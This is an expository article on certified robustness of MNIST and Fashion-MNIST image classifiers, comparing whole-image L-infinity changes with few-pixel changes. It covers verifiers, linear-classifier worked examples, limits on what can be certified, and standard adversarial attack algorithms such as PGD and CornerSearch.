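# Certified robustness of image classifiers to L-infinity perturbations: changes to the whole image and changes to a subset of pixels

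## What a robustness guarantee says, and against which changes

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind to a particular picture can alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers every permitted change, including those nobody has tried. Much of the work on certificates uses small pictures, especially the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. It considers both small changes to any or all of the pixels and changes limited to some of the pixels, which may be small or as large as the pixel's range allows.

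The weakness that robustness guarantees address became widely known in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past a trained classifier by adding a computed disturbance to its input, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep networks for images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to these two papers. Szegedy's group coined the term *adversarial example* for an image that people cannot tell from a legitimate one but the network misclassifies. Such disturbances take little computation to find, but Brau and colleagues note that they rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Testing a classifier with random changes is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has this weakness.

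### The images, the classifier and its margin

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a digit from 0 to 9 on a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers. The files store these numbers as whole grey levels from 0 to 255, and papers on robustness usually divide them by 255, so that an image $x$ becomes a point in $[0,1]^{784}$. LeCun and colleagues scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the larger grid, which leaves a border of background pixels at 0. They describe 0 as white and 255 as black. Other authors reverse the colours, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) does for the related dataset Fashion-MNIST. With 0 as black and 1 as white, a digit is a pale stroke on a black background. The choice of colour names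 does not affect any proof.

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST from a clothing retailer's product photographs. It has the same image size and file format as MNIST, and the same split into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its ten classes are garments, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart than MNIST's digits. In the paper's benchmark, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) with identical settings scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

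A classifier for either collection is a function $f$ from the 784 pixel values to ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the *margin* is

$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others. Suppose a picture of a 3 gets a score of 4.1 for "3", 2.6 for "8" and less for everything else. The margin is 1.5. The answer is correct as long as the margin is positive, and an attacker's whole task is to push it to zero or below.

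### Which pixels may change, and by how much

Two choices settle what an attacker may do: the pixels that may change, and the distance each may move. Let $S$ be a set of pixels and $\varepsilon$ a limit. The images within reach of $x$ are

$$R(x; S, \varepsilon) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^{784} : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \in S,\;\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin S \,\}.$$

All the attacks that matter here are cases of this one set, or unions of such cases.

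If $S$ contains all 784 pixels, the attack is a *whole-image attack*, also called an L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, so a limit on that distance applies to each pixel separately. If $S$ is a smaller set chosen in advance, the attack is a *fixed-subset attack*. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 1$ can change each pixel in $S$ to any value in that range. Such an attack has the *full range*.

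In a *few-pixel attack* the attacker first looks at the image and then picks any $k$ pixels. The reachable set is the union over all the possible choices,

$$R_k(x; \varepsilon) = \bigcup_{|S| = k} R(x; S, \varepsilon),$$

usually with the full range. The literature calls this an L0 attack, because the L0 "norm" of a change is the number of pixels that differ. The union has very many members, about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ for five pixels out of 784 by the count in Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*. A *patch attack* is a full-range change to one connected block of pixels whose position the attacker chooses, so its union runs only over the sets $S$ that form such a block.

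These sets are easiest to picture for an image of three pixels, because each such image is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. One example is the middle point, where all three pixels are 0.5.

| Attack | Reachable images |
|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 0.1 | A small solid cube of side 0.2 around the point |
| Fixed subset (pixels 1 and 2), ε = 0.1 | A flat square of side 0.2 |
| Fixed subset (pixels 1 and 2), full range | A flat square that cuts right across the large cube |
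| Any one pixel, full range | Three rods that cross at the point and end at the walls |
| Any two pixels, full range | Three flat squares, each cutting across the large cube, that meet at the point |

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, draw the last of these as three planes inside a box. They stress that such a shape is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points may leave it. In the one-pixel case, for example, an attacker can reach (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 0.5), but not the point halfway between them, (0.75, 0.75, 0.5), because it has two changed pixels. The whole-image and fixed-subset sets are boxes, which are convex. Convexity matters for proofs because the standard methods for bounding a network work with convex sets.

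Images of real digits are seldom in the middle of the cube. A background pixel at 0 can only get brighter, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it ranges over $[0, 0.1]$. Some papers, such as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), omit this limit on pixel values from their formula for the L-infinity set. A proof using that formula is still valid, because a guarantee over the larger set also covers the smaller one.

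By the same reasoning, a guarantee against the whole-image attack at $\varepsilon$ also holds for every fixed subset and for any choice of a few pixels, as long as those pixels change by at most $\varepsilon$. It does not cover a single pixel changing from black to white. A guarantee against changes to any $k$ pixels over the full range covers every fixed subset of up to $k$ pixels, but it does not cover small changes to all 784 pixels at once.

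Papers tend to write the size $\varepsilon$ as a decimal for MNIST and as a fraction of 255 for colour photographs, sometimes using both in the same paragraph. On the scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 25.5 grey levels, which means 25 for images stored in whole grey levels. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives results at 0.3 for MNIST and at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. These limits are 76.5 and 8 grey levels, so the MNIST limit is almost ten times as large. In Deng and colleagues' paper, $\varepsilon$ is a number of pixels, so their "$\varepsilon = 5$" is $k = 5$ in the notation above.

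### The certificate and the programs that look for one

Write $R(x)$ for whichever reachable set the attack defines. A certificate for $x$ is a proof that

$$\min_{x' \in R(x)} M(x') > 0.$$

If the smallest margin in the set is positive, every margin is positive, and no permitted change can produce a wrong answer. Maleki and colleagues write the same condition with the sign reversed. They maximise the wrong class's score minus the right class's and require the maximum to be negative.

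The three-pixel image shows how much depends on the set. Suppose its margin is

$$M(x') = 0.6 + 2(x'_1 - 0.5) + (x'_2 - 0.5) + (x'_3 - 0.5).$$

A whole-image attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower the margin by at most $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$, from 0.6 to 0.2, so the certificate holds. An attacker who may choose any one pixel and change it over the full range can set the first pixel to 0, which lowers the margin by 1.0 to −0.4, so there is no certificate. If the attacker may change only the third pixel, again over the full range, the margin can fall only to 0.1, so the same classifier is certified on the same image.

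This margin is a linear function, so one line of arithmetic gives its minimum. A neural network has no such formula, and there are too many images to check one by one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every pixel of a stored MNIST digit has at least 26 permitted grey levels, so there are more than $10^{1100}$ images around a single digit. A *verifier*, a program that looks for certificates, therefore has to analyze the whole set at once.

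A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies wrongly. Sound verifiers usually compute a lower bound on the true minimum of the margin. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum. A negative bound is inconclusive, because a crude calculation may give −0.2 when the true minimum is 0.3. A verifier that stops at this point and returns "unknown" is *incomplete*. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier settles every case, either with a proof or by finding an image in $R(x)$ that the network gets wrong. Li (2023) observes in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* that a program that never certifies anything is sound but useless, so incomplete verifiers should be compared by how close their bounds come to the true minimum.

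Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind of unit that replaces negative values with zero. No known method avoids running times that grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Li puts all complete methods for robustness in this exponential-time category.

Soundness also depends on the program that computes the certificate and everything that program uses. Deng and colleagues prove that their verifier is sound and complete, provided that the optimisation solver it calls is also sound and complete. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) proves properties of the certifying program and describes an earlier, unverified implementation of the same approach as potentially unsound. Some certificates are probabilistic by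 design, and Li's definition includes methods that may be wrong with a small probability chosen beforehand.

The formula also keeps the label $y$ for every image in $R(x)$, whether or not a person would still read a 3 there, so the attack must be chosen to leave the digit recognisable. Many papers measure the margin from the class that the network predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can therefore get a certificate that it will stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

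### Three accuracies and their order

Test results therefore count only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images with a positive margin. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack program has searched $R(x)$ for a failure. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate. Behind the last two stands a quantity that nobody may be able to compute, the *true robust accuracy*: the share of test images for which the minimum margin really is positive. The order is

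$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

The first inequality follows from soundness, which means that an image with a valid certificate is robust. A robust image may still lack a certificate because the verifier's bound was too loose. The second holds because no attack can succeed on a robust image, while an attack can easily fail on a fragile one. Li's main argument against relying on attacks is that a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust when their designers tested them. The third inequality holds because the unaltered image is itself in $R(x)$.

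In an experiment by Maleki and colleagues on MNIST, a whole-image attack put the upper limit on robust accuracy at 48%. A slow verifier based on semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation) certified 22% of the images by itself in 156 minutes, and failed to converge on some of the rest. When they ran a faster, cruder verifier first and used the slow one only on images still without a certificate, the certified share rose to 36% and the time fell to 72 minutes. The network was the same in both runs, with a true robust accuracy between 36% and 48%. The 12-point gap consists of undecided images, with neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

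Such a bracket is valid only if both ends refer to the same network, the same test images and the same reachable set, and published record figures often do not. The survey *SoK* (2020), in a table of results up to August 2022, lists a best certified accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with more than 65% under strong attacks. Those records come from different networks, so a single network's true figure may not lie between them. The terminology can also mislead. Maleki and colleagues call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", which many readers would take to mean accuracy under attack.

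### Why researchers still use small digits

MNIST is close to solved as a recognition task. Xiao and colleagues cite accuracies above 99.7%, and they attribute its lasting popularity to its size, which lets researchers check an idea quickly. The size also helps work on certificates, because on small enough networks a complete verifier can finish and give the true robust accuracy on a set of test images. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) did this for MNIST networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values, and compared the exact figures with the accuracy under a standard attack. The gap narrowed as the networks were trained against stronger changes. Measuring how far the attack overstated robustness required the exact figures. Even for these networks, a larger $\varepsilon$ made verification slower.

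High clean accuracy also helps, because when a network classifies nearly every unaltered digit correctly, almost all of the shortfall in its certified accuracy must come from fragility or a weak proof rather than ordinary mistakes. However, the methods look better on digits than on harder images. The same *SoK* table that lists 40.06% for CIFAR-10 lists over 93% for MNIST, at a perturbation limit almost ten times as large.

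## What geometry shows: small changes everywhere against large changes in a few places

A certificate for changes of up to ε across the whole image also covers changes of up to ε to any subset of pixels. But it neither implies nor is implied by a certificate that lets at most k pixels take any value in the valid range. The sets of images the two attacks can reach share only those in which at most k pixels have changed, each by at most ε. Outside that overlap, a certificate against one attack does not guarantee robustness to the other, because for any image outside the certified set, some classifier is correct on the whole set but wrong on that image.

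A certificate for one kind of perturbation also covers smaller perturbations of that kind. For example, a certificate at ε = 0.2 covers ε = 0.1, and a certificate for ten changed pixels covers five. A certificate for any k changed pixels also covers every patch of up to k pixels, but a certificate for a k-pixel patch does not cover k scattered pixels.

### A linear classifier under both attacks

A linear classifier shows how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be, because its worst case has an exact formula. Against one rival class, its margin is

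$$M(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$ in the correct class's score minus its weight in the rival's, and $b$ is a constant. With ten classes there are nine such margins, and all nine must stay positive. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens pixels with negative ones. Let $r_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has in the harmful direction: $x_i$ if the weight is positive, $1 - x_i$ if it is negative. The largest possible losses of margin are

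$$\text{whole image at } \varepsilon:\ \sum_i |w_i| \min(\varepsilon, r_i), \qquad \text{any } k \text{ pixels, full range: the sum of the } k \text{ largest } |w_i|\, r_i.$$

If every pixel has room to change by ε, the first loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Both formulas are exact because each pixel adds its own term to the margin and the attacker can push all the permitted pixels to their worst values at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the same two rules to bound the units of a neural network. They note that the few-pixel minimum stays the same over the convex hull of the few-pixel set, the smallest convex set that contains it.

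Suppose two classifiers both give a margin of 1 to an image in which every pixel is 0.5. Classifier A has 784 weights of size 0.01. Classifier B has ten weights of size 0.5, and its other weights are zero.

| | A: 784 weights of 0.01 | B: ten weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 7.84 | 5 |
| Loss under the whole-image attack, ε = 0.15 | 1.176 (fails) | 0.75 (holds) |
| Loss under five full-range changes | 0.025 (holds) | 1.25 (fails) |
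| Certificates exist for ε below | about 0.128 | 0.2 |
| Certificates exist for k up to | 199 | 3 |

The whole-image attacker gains a little from every pixel with nonzero weight, so A's many tiny weights add up to a large loss. The few-pixel attacker gains only from the pixels with the largest weights, and none of A's weights are large. Neither result can be inferred from the other, since A is the weaker classifier against whole-image changes but the stronger by a factor of more than sixty against changes to a few pixels.

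Pixels in real digits do not all have the same room to change, as they do in the mid-grey image. A black background pixel with a positive weight has $r_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to either loss, however large the weight is. A linear classifier's robustness on a given digit therefore depends on the pixel values as well as the weights.

### How training shifts the weights

The difference between A and B also appears when people train linear classifiers to withstand attacks. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier result about support vector machines. Under mild conditions, training against the worst disturbance of the training data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the shape of the disturbance determines the penalty. Small disturbances of every input correspond to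 a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero, as in B. If the attacker's total change is limited instead, the penalty is on the largest absolute weight and tends to produce even weights, as in A.

The L1 distance is the total change summed over all pixels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing k pixels produces a total change of at most k. A certificate for every total change up to k therefore covers attacks that change up to k pixels by any amount within that range.

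Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on spam filtering, with 200 features that each record whether a word is present, and on malicious PDF files, with 114 keyword counts. As the attacker changed more features, the support vector machine that penalizes its largest weight lost performance most gradually. Their MNIST example, in which they alter a 9 so that the classifiers label it an 8, is only an illustration. In the PDF test, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, just as black background pixels can be brightened but not darkened. One classifier with less even weights was more secure there than a standard support vector machine, so evenness is a good guide to security only when the attacker can both raise and lower the inputs.

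*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives direct evidence on whole-image attacks, from linear classifiers that were trained on pairs of MNIST digits and then had more and more of their weights removed. The sparser classifiers tended to resist L-infinity attacks better, until so few weights remained that clean accuracy fell. Against attacks limited by Euclidean distance (L2), they did no better than the dense ones and sometimes slightly worse. These results support B's advantage under small changes, but they do not test its weakness to large ones.

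### Whether one classifier can resist both

The formulas allow a classifier to withstand both attacks, and averaging the scores of A and B gives one that does. Its loss under each attack is at most the average of theirs, which is 0.963 for the whole-image attack at 0.15 and 0.638 for five full-range changes. Both are below its margin of 1, so the margin stays positive under either attack.

Averaging does not always work so well. At ε = 0.19 and k = 8, B still withstands the whole-image attack and A still withstands the few-pixel attack. But if the weights of A and B have matching signs, their average loses 1.22 under the whole-image attack and 1.02 under the few-pixel attack, and fails both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) warn of this outcome for ensembles in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

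Separate certificates against two attacks also do not cover an attacker who combines them. If an attacker changes five pixels over the full range and every other pixel by 0.15, with matching signs, the average of A and B loses 1.41, although it is certified against each attack separately. Tramèr and Boneh prove a stronger guarantee for linear classifiers when the attacker has to split a budget, for example by using 30% of one permitted L1 or L-infinity change and 70% of another. The loss is then at most a weighted average of the two separate losses, so a classifier that withstands both attacks also withstands every such mixture. The proof does not cover an attacker who can use both budgets in full.

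The margin of 1 in the example was a free choice. In practice, which weights can separate the classes depends on the data, and for some data no classifier of any kind resists both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

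With $d = 784$ and $\eta = 1/14$, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all of them has the right sign 97.7% of the time. Shifting each one by $2\eta$, or about 0.14, toward the wrong sign makes the sum wrong just as often. That shift is too small to flip the strong feature, but an attacker who can make a larger change can flip it by changing only one number.

Their theorem states that, for every classifier, the error rate under L-infinity changes of size $2\eta$ and the error rate under L1 changes of total size 2 average at least one half. A classifier that ignores its input already achieves one half. The proof pairs two attacks. The L-infinity attacker can shift the weak features of a +1 example to match the pattern of class −1, while the strong feature still points to +1. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a −1 example, an L1 change of exactly 2, while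 the weak features still point to −1. The two results have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is wrong for one of them. The L1 attacker changes only one feature, so the argument also holds for a few-pixel attack with k = 1.

This theorem concerns one invented distribution, whose features are not restricted to values between 0 and 1. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are far simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. The theorem does rule out any method that would resist both attacks on every data distribution.

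### When a changed pixel has no limit

A's resistance to 199 changes depends on pixel values being bounded. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can set k inputs to any real number. This attacker can defeat A by changing a single input, because a large enough value outweighs all the other terms even when its weight is only 0.01.

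The remedy is to compute the terms $w_i x_i$, sort them, leave out the k largest and the k smallest, and add up the rest. If a changed input makes its term enormous, that term is left out. After k terms change, each value that remains lies between the original values k places below and k places above it in the sorted list. The trimmed sum is therefore never less than the sum of the original terms without the 2k largest, however large the changes are.

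Trimming works as a defence only if the evidence is spread across many pixels. Suppose all the weights of A and B are positive. With k = 5, trimming lowers A's margin from 1 to 0.95, and no five changes of any size can lower it further. Trimming also removes five of the ten pixels that produce B's whole score, which lowers B's margin to −0.25 even without an attack.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that trimming is close to the best possible when the two classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite means and independent noise in each input. If the number of changed inputs that a classifier tolerates is written as a power of the total number of inputs, the exponent for the trimmed classifier with well-chosen weights approaches the exponent for the best possible classifier as the total grows. This result concerns the limit and gives no certificate for a particular digit.

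### Near-binary digits and pixel rounding

Small changes are much easier to resist than large ones on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that in an average MNIST image over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0. At ε = 0.3, only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the midpoint, about 47 out of 784.

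Tramèr and colleagues put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network trained without attacked images. Under a whole-image attack that takes repeated steps along the network's gradient, its error was at most 11.4%, similar to that of a network by Madry and colleagues that had been trained at length on attacked images. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, likewise concluded that Madry's network does not do much better than simple rounding and remains highly susceptible to L0 and L2 changes.

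Rounding gives no protection against a flipped pixel, because a pixel that has gone from 0 to 1 is already at a rounded value. It can also enlarge a small change, since a pixel that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 changes from 0 to 1 after rounding. In effect, rounding turns a whole-image attack into a fixed-subset attack, because the network after the rounding step receives black-and-white images in which the attacker can flip any pixel that began within ε of 0.5, but no others.

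To show how narrow this robustness is, Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees. The rounding classifier and Madry's network both still had error rates below 5%. Adding a whole-image attack at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of both to 65%. When the researchers also flipped five randomly chosen pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%. Even randomly chosen flips therefore lowered accuracy by more than 15 points on images that were already rotated and attacked, though the test does not measure the effect of the flips alone.

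### A certificate from rounding alone

Because so few pixels can cross the midpoint, a verifier can sometimes check every outcome. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents such a verifier. The method replaces each pixel with the nearer of two fixed values, chosen from the most common pixel values in the training images. For a given digit and ε, the verifier lists the pixels that could end up at either value, forms every combination, and runs the network on all of them. If the network classifies every combination correctly, the digit is certified. The verifier needs no bounds on the network's inner units, so it works for any network.

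The drawback is that each extra uncertain pixel doubles the work. Chen and colleagues set a limit of between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$ combinations per digit and counted every digit above the limit as a failure. Their results for the 10,000 MNIST test images were:

| ε | Certified | Wrong for at least one combination | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
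| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, this simple method beat the 94.18% that Chen and colleagues cite as the best earlier figure. The sharp drop at larger ε comes almost entirely from the last column. A small part of the drop at 0.15 may be due to the lower limit, which was $2^{26}$ there and $2^{30}$ at 0.1.

The paper calls these percentages "estimated" because they estimate the share of all possible digits that would get a certificate, which nobody can compute without access to every digit people might write. The proof for each certified digit is exact, since the computer checks the digit exhaustively. Chen and colleagues measure the share on the test images, which makes it certified accuracy in the usual sense. They also give a lower figure that accounts for sampling error. If the test images are independent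 draws from the same source, at least 94.97% of all digits from that source are robust at ε = 0.1, with 99% confidence.

The 4.31% at ε = 0.3 is a poor estimate of the classifier's robustness. When Chen and colleagues attacked their rounding classifier at the same ε, with an adversarially trained network after the rounding step, it was still 97.24% accurate. The true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures. For the median digit, they count about 47 pixels whose rounded value can change, giving $2^{47}$ (roughly 140 trillion) combinations.

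Rounding in front of an ordinary network also protected it less against their attacks than in the test by Tramèr and colleagues, where the error was 11.4% (88.6% accuracy). The attack they used replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients, because true rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under this attack was 75.39%, or 80.91% after retraining on rounded images. Without rounding, the ordinary network's accuracy was zero. The networks differ, so the attack may not account for the whole difference from the result of Tramèr and colleagues.

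The benefit shrinks on other images. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, rounding raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to 38.07%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. For an adversarially trained network, it lowered both accuracies. Chen and colleagues attribute this to two conflicting needs. The permitted values must be far enough apart that an attacker cannot push a pixel from one to the next, but close enough together to preserve what distinguishes the classes. If one kind of garment had pixels near 0.6 and another had pixels near 1, rounding to 0 and 1 would erase the difference. For CIFAR-10 they used 300 permitted colours, and the median photograph had about $300^{276}$ possible outcomes.

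### Ceilings on ε and k

Some guarantees are impossible for every classifier, regardless of architecture or training. For the whole-image attack, the mid-grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every image. If a 3 and an 8 both had certificates at ε = 0.5, the classifier would have to label the grey image as both a 3 and an 8. So at ε = 0.5, only images of one class can have certificates, which is about a tenth of the test set when there are ten classes of similar size.

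The same reasoning applies to any two images with different labels. If no pixel differs between them by more than D, the image halfway between is within D/2 of both, so they cannot both have certificates at ε = D/2. For two different digits, this limit is usually close to 0.5, because one digit's stroke crosses the other's background and D is close to 1. If images had only black and white pixels, rounding would achieve this limit, giving every correctly classified image a certificate for every ε below 0.5.

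The ceiling is also useful for testing attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, advises them to verify that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the permitted change is large. On MNIST, this must happen by ε = 0.5, because an attack can then replace every digit with the same mid-grey image. An attack at that ε that leaves half the digits correctly classified is therefore weak. The largest sensible ε may be well below 0.5, since a permitted change can alter which digit a person sees while the classifier's answer stays the same, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates for certified MNIST defences.

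For few-pixel attacks, the largest k that can be certified depends on how many pixels differ between images with different labels. Suppose a 3 and an 8 differ in 30 pixels. Copying 15 of those pixels from the 8 into the 3 gives a hybrid that differs from each original in 15 pixels, so the two cannot both have certificates for k = 15. In general, two images with different labels that differ in 2k pixels or fewer cannot both have certificates for k. No two images can differ in more than 784 pixels, so at k = 392 only one class can have certificates.

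The upper limit on certifiable k is much lower for thin digits, because an attacker can erase a digit by setting each of its lit pixels to 0. If a 1 and a 7 each have 60 lit pixels, both are within 60 pixel changes of the completely black image, so at most one of them can have a certificate for k = 60. The black image limits these certificates in the same way that the mid-grey image limits certificates for small changes to the whole image.

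## What attacks on trained digit classifiers show

The quickest way to test a deep network's robustness is to attack it. A successful attack proves that the network fails on the altered image, because anyone can count the changed pixels, measure the largest change and run the network on the result, but an unsuccessful attack may only have been too weak. Attacks on MNIST networks have shown that a network can be robust to small changes across the whole image and still be extremely vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels. In several cases from the same experiments, a weak attack made a network look far more robust than it was.

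### How a whole-image attack searches

The standard whole-image attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it. It works on the network's *loss*, a number that rises as the scores shift from the correct class toward the others. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attack has six steps:

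1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Brighten every pixel with a positive rate and darken every pixel with a negative one, all by the same small step η.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, checking whether the network's answer is wrong.
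6. If it is still right, start again from another random image.

If $g_i$ is the rate for pixel $i$, steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\{u_i,\ \max\{l_i,\ x'_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\}\}, \qquad l_i = \max(0, x_i - \varepsilon),\quad u_i = \min(1, x_i + \varepsilon).$$

The attack uses only the sign of each rate because every pixel has its own allowance, so even a pixel with little influence should move as far as it can. On a linear classifier the signs never change, so the steps end at the exact worst case. In a deep network the signs change from one image to the next, and the search can get stuck at an image where no small step raises the loss, although a worse image exists elsewhere. Restarts reduce this risk but do not remove it. A fixed-subset attack applies the same steps only to the pixels in S.

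PGD is also used in *adversarial training*, which attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, call this use of PGD the de facto standard. Madry and colleagues trained their public MNIST network this way for ε = 0.3, and it became the usual target for researchers testing the limits of such training.

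### How few-pixel attacks choose their pixels

A few-pixel attacker must choose which pixels to change and how to change them. Finding the smallest set of pixels that works is NP-hard, so every practical attack uses a heuristic. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse-RS* that PGD gives accurate estimates for L-infinity and L2 attacks but not for L0 (few-pixel) attacks, because its small continuous steps are poorly suited to changing only a few pixels.

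The simplest shortcut is a greedy search, as in JSMA, an early attack that repeatedly changes the pixels whose gradients predict the largest effect. A bad early choice can make it change many extra pixels. CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, needs the network's scores but no gradients. It first tries setting each pixel of a digit to black and to white, which takes 1,568 runs of the network, and ranks these single changes by how much they favor a wrong class. It then draws k changes at random from the top 100, with the first 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last, and applies them together. If 1,000 draws for each class all fail, it raises k by one, up to 50.

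Sparse-RS changes a fixed number of pixels, k. It starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme values, then swaps some of them for others and keeps each swap only if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. The pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues uses only the network's predicted labels. It adds black and white specks to the image until the network misclassifies it, then restores changed pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. It stops when restoring any one of the remaining changed pixels would correct the label, though a different, smaller set of pixels might also have worked.

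Other attacks use gradients to choose which pixels to change. PGD₀, also by Croce and Hein, takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps the changes to only k pixels. It favors pixels that have a large gradient and room to change in the direction of the step, so it drops a black pixel that the step would darken. SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, changes the most influential pixel as far as allowed, and continues with the next until the image crosses the boundary.

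Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed pixels with a smooth stand-in,

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can lower the total gradually. After each step the program erases every change below a threshold, which begins at 0.3. It raises the threshold while the network is wrong, to shed more pixels, and lowers it while the network is right. At the end it returns the misclassified image with the fewest changes. Cinà and colleagues report higher success rates, fewer changed inputs and shorter running times than competing sparse attacks on MNIST and two collections of photographs. That speed also makes the attack useful for weeding out fragile images before a slow verifier starts.

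These methods can give very different estimates of a network's robustness. On one MNIST network with 99.66% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein found that the median number of changed pixels was 46 for JSMA, 12 for SparseFool, 8 for the pointwise attack and 7 for CornerSearch. Someone who tried only JSMA would have overestimated the median number of pixels an attacker needs to change by a factor of more than six.

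### Six digit classifiers under three kinds of attack

Schott and colleagues compared six classifiers. Two were ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs), one of which rounded its input pixels to 0 or 1. The third, a baseline, was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The fourth was Madry's adversarially trained network. The last two were versions of their own *analysis by synthesis* model (ABS), one with rounding and one without.

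ABS has ten separate generators, each trained to draw digits of one class. To classify an image, ABS has each generator make 8,000 random attempts at imitating it, then refines the best attempt with 50 gradient steps. It picks the class whose generator explains the image best. Schott and colleagues expected this design to make the class scores change gradually as the image changes.

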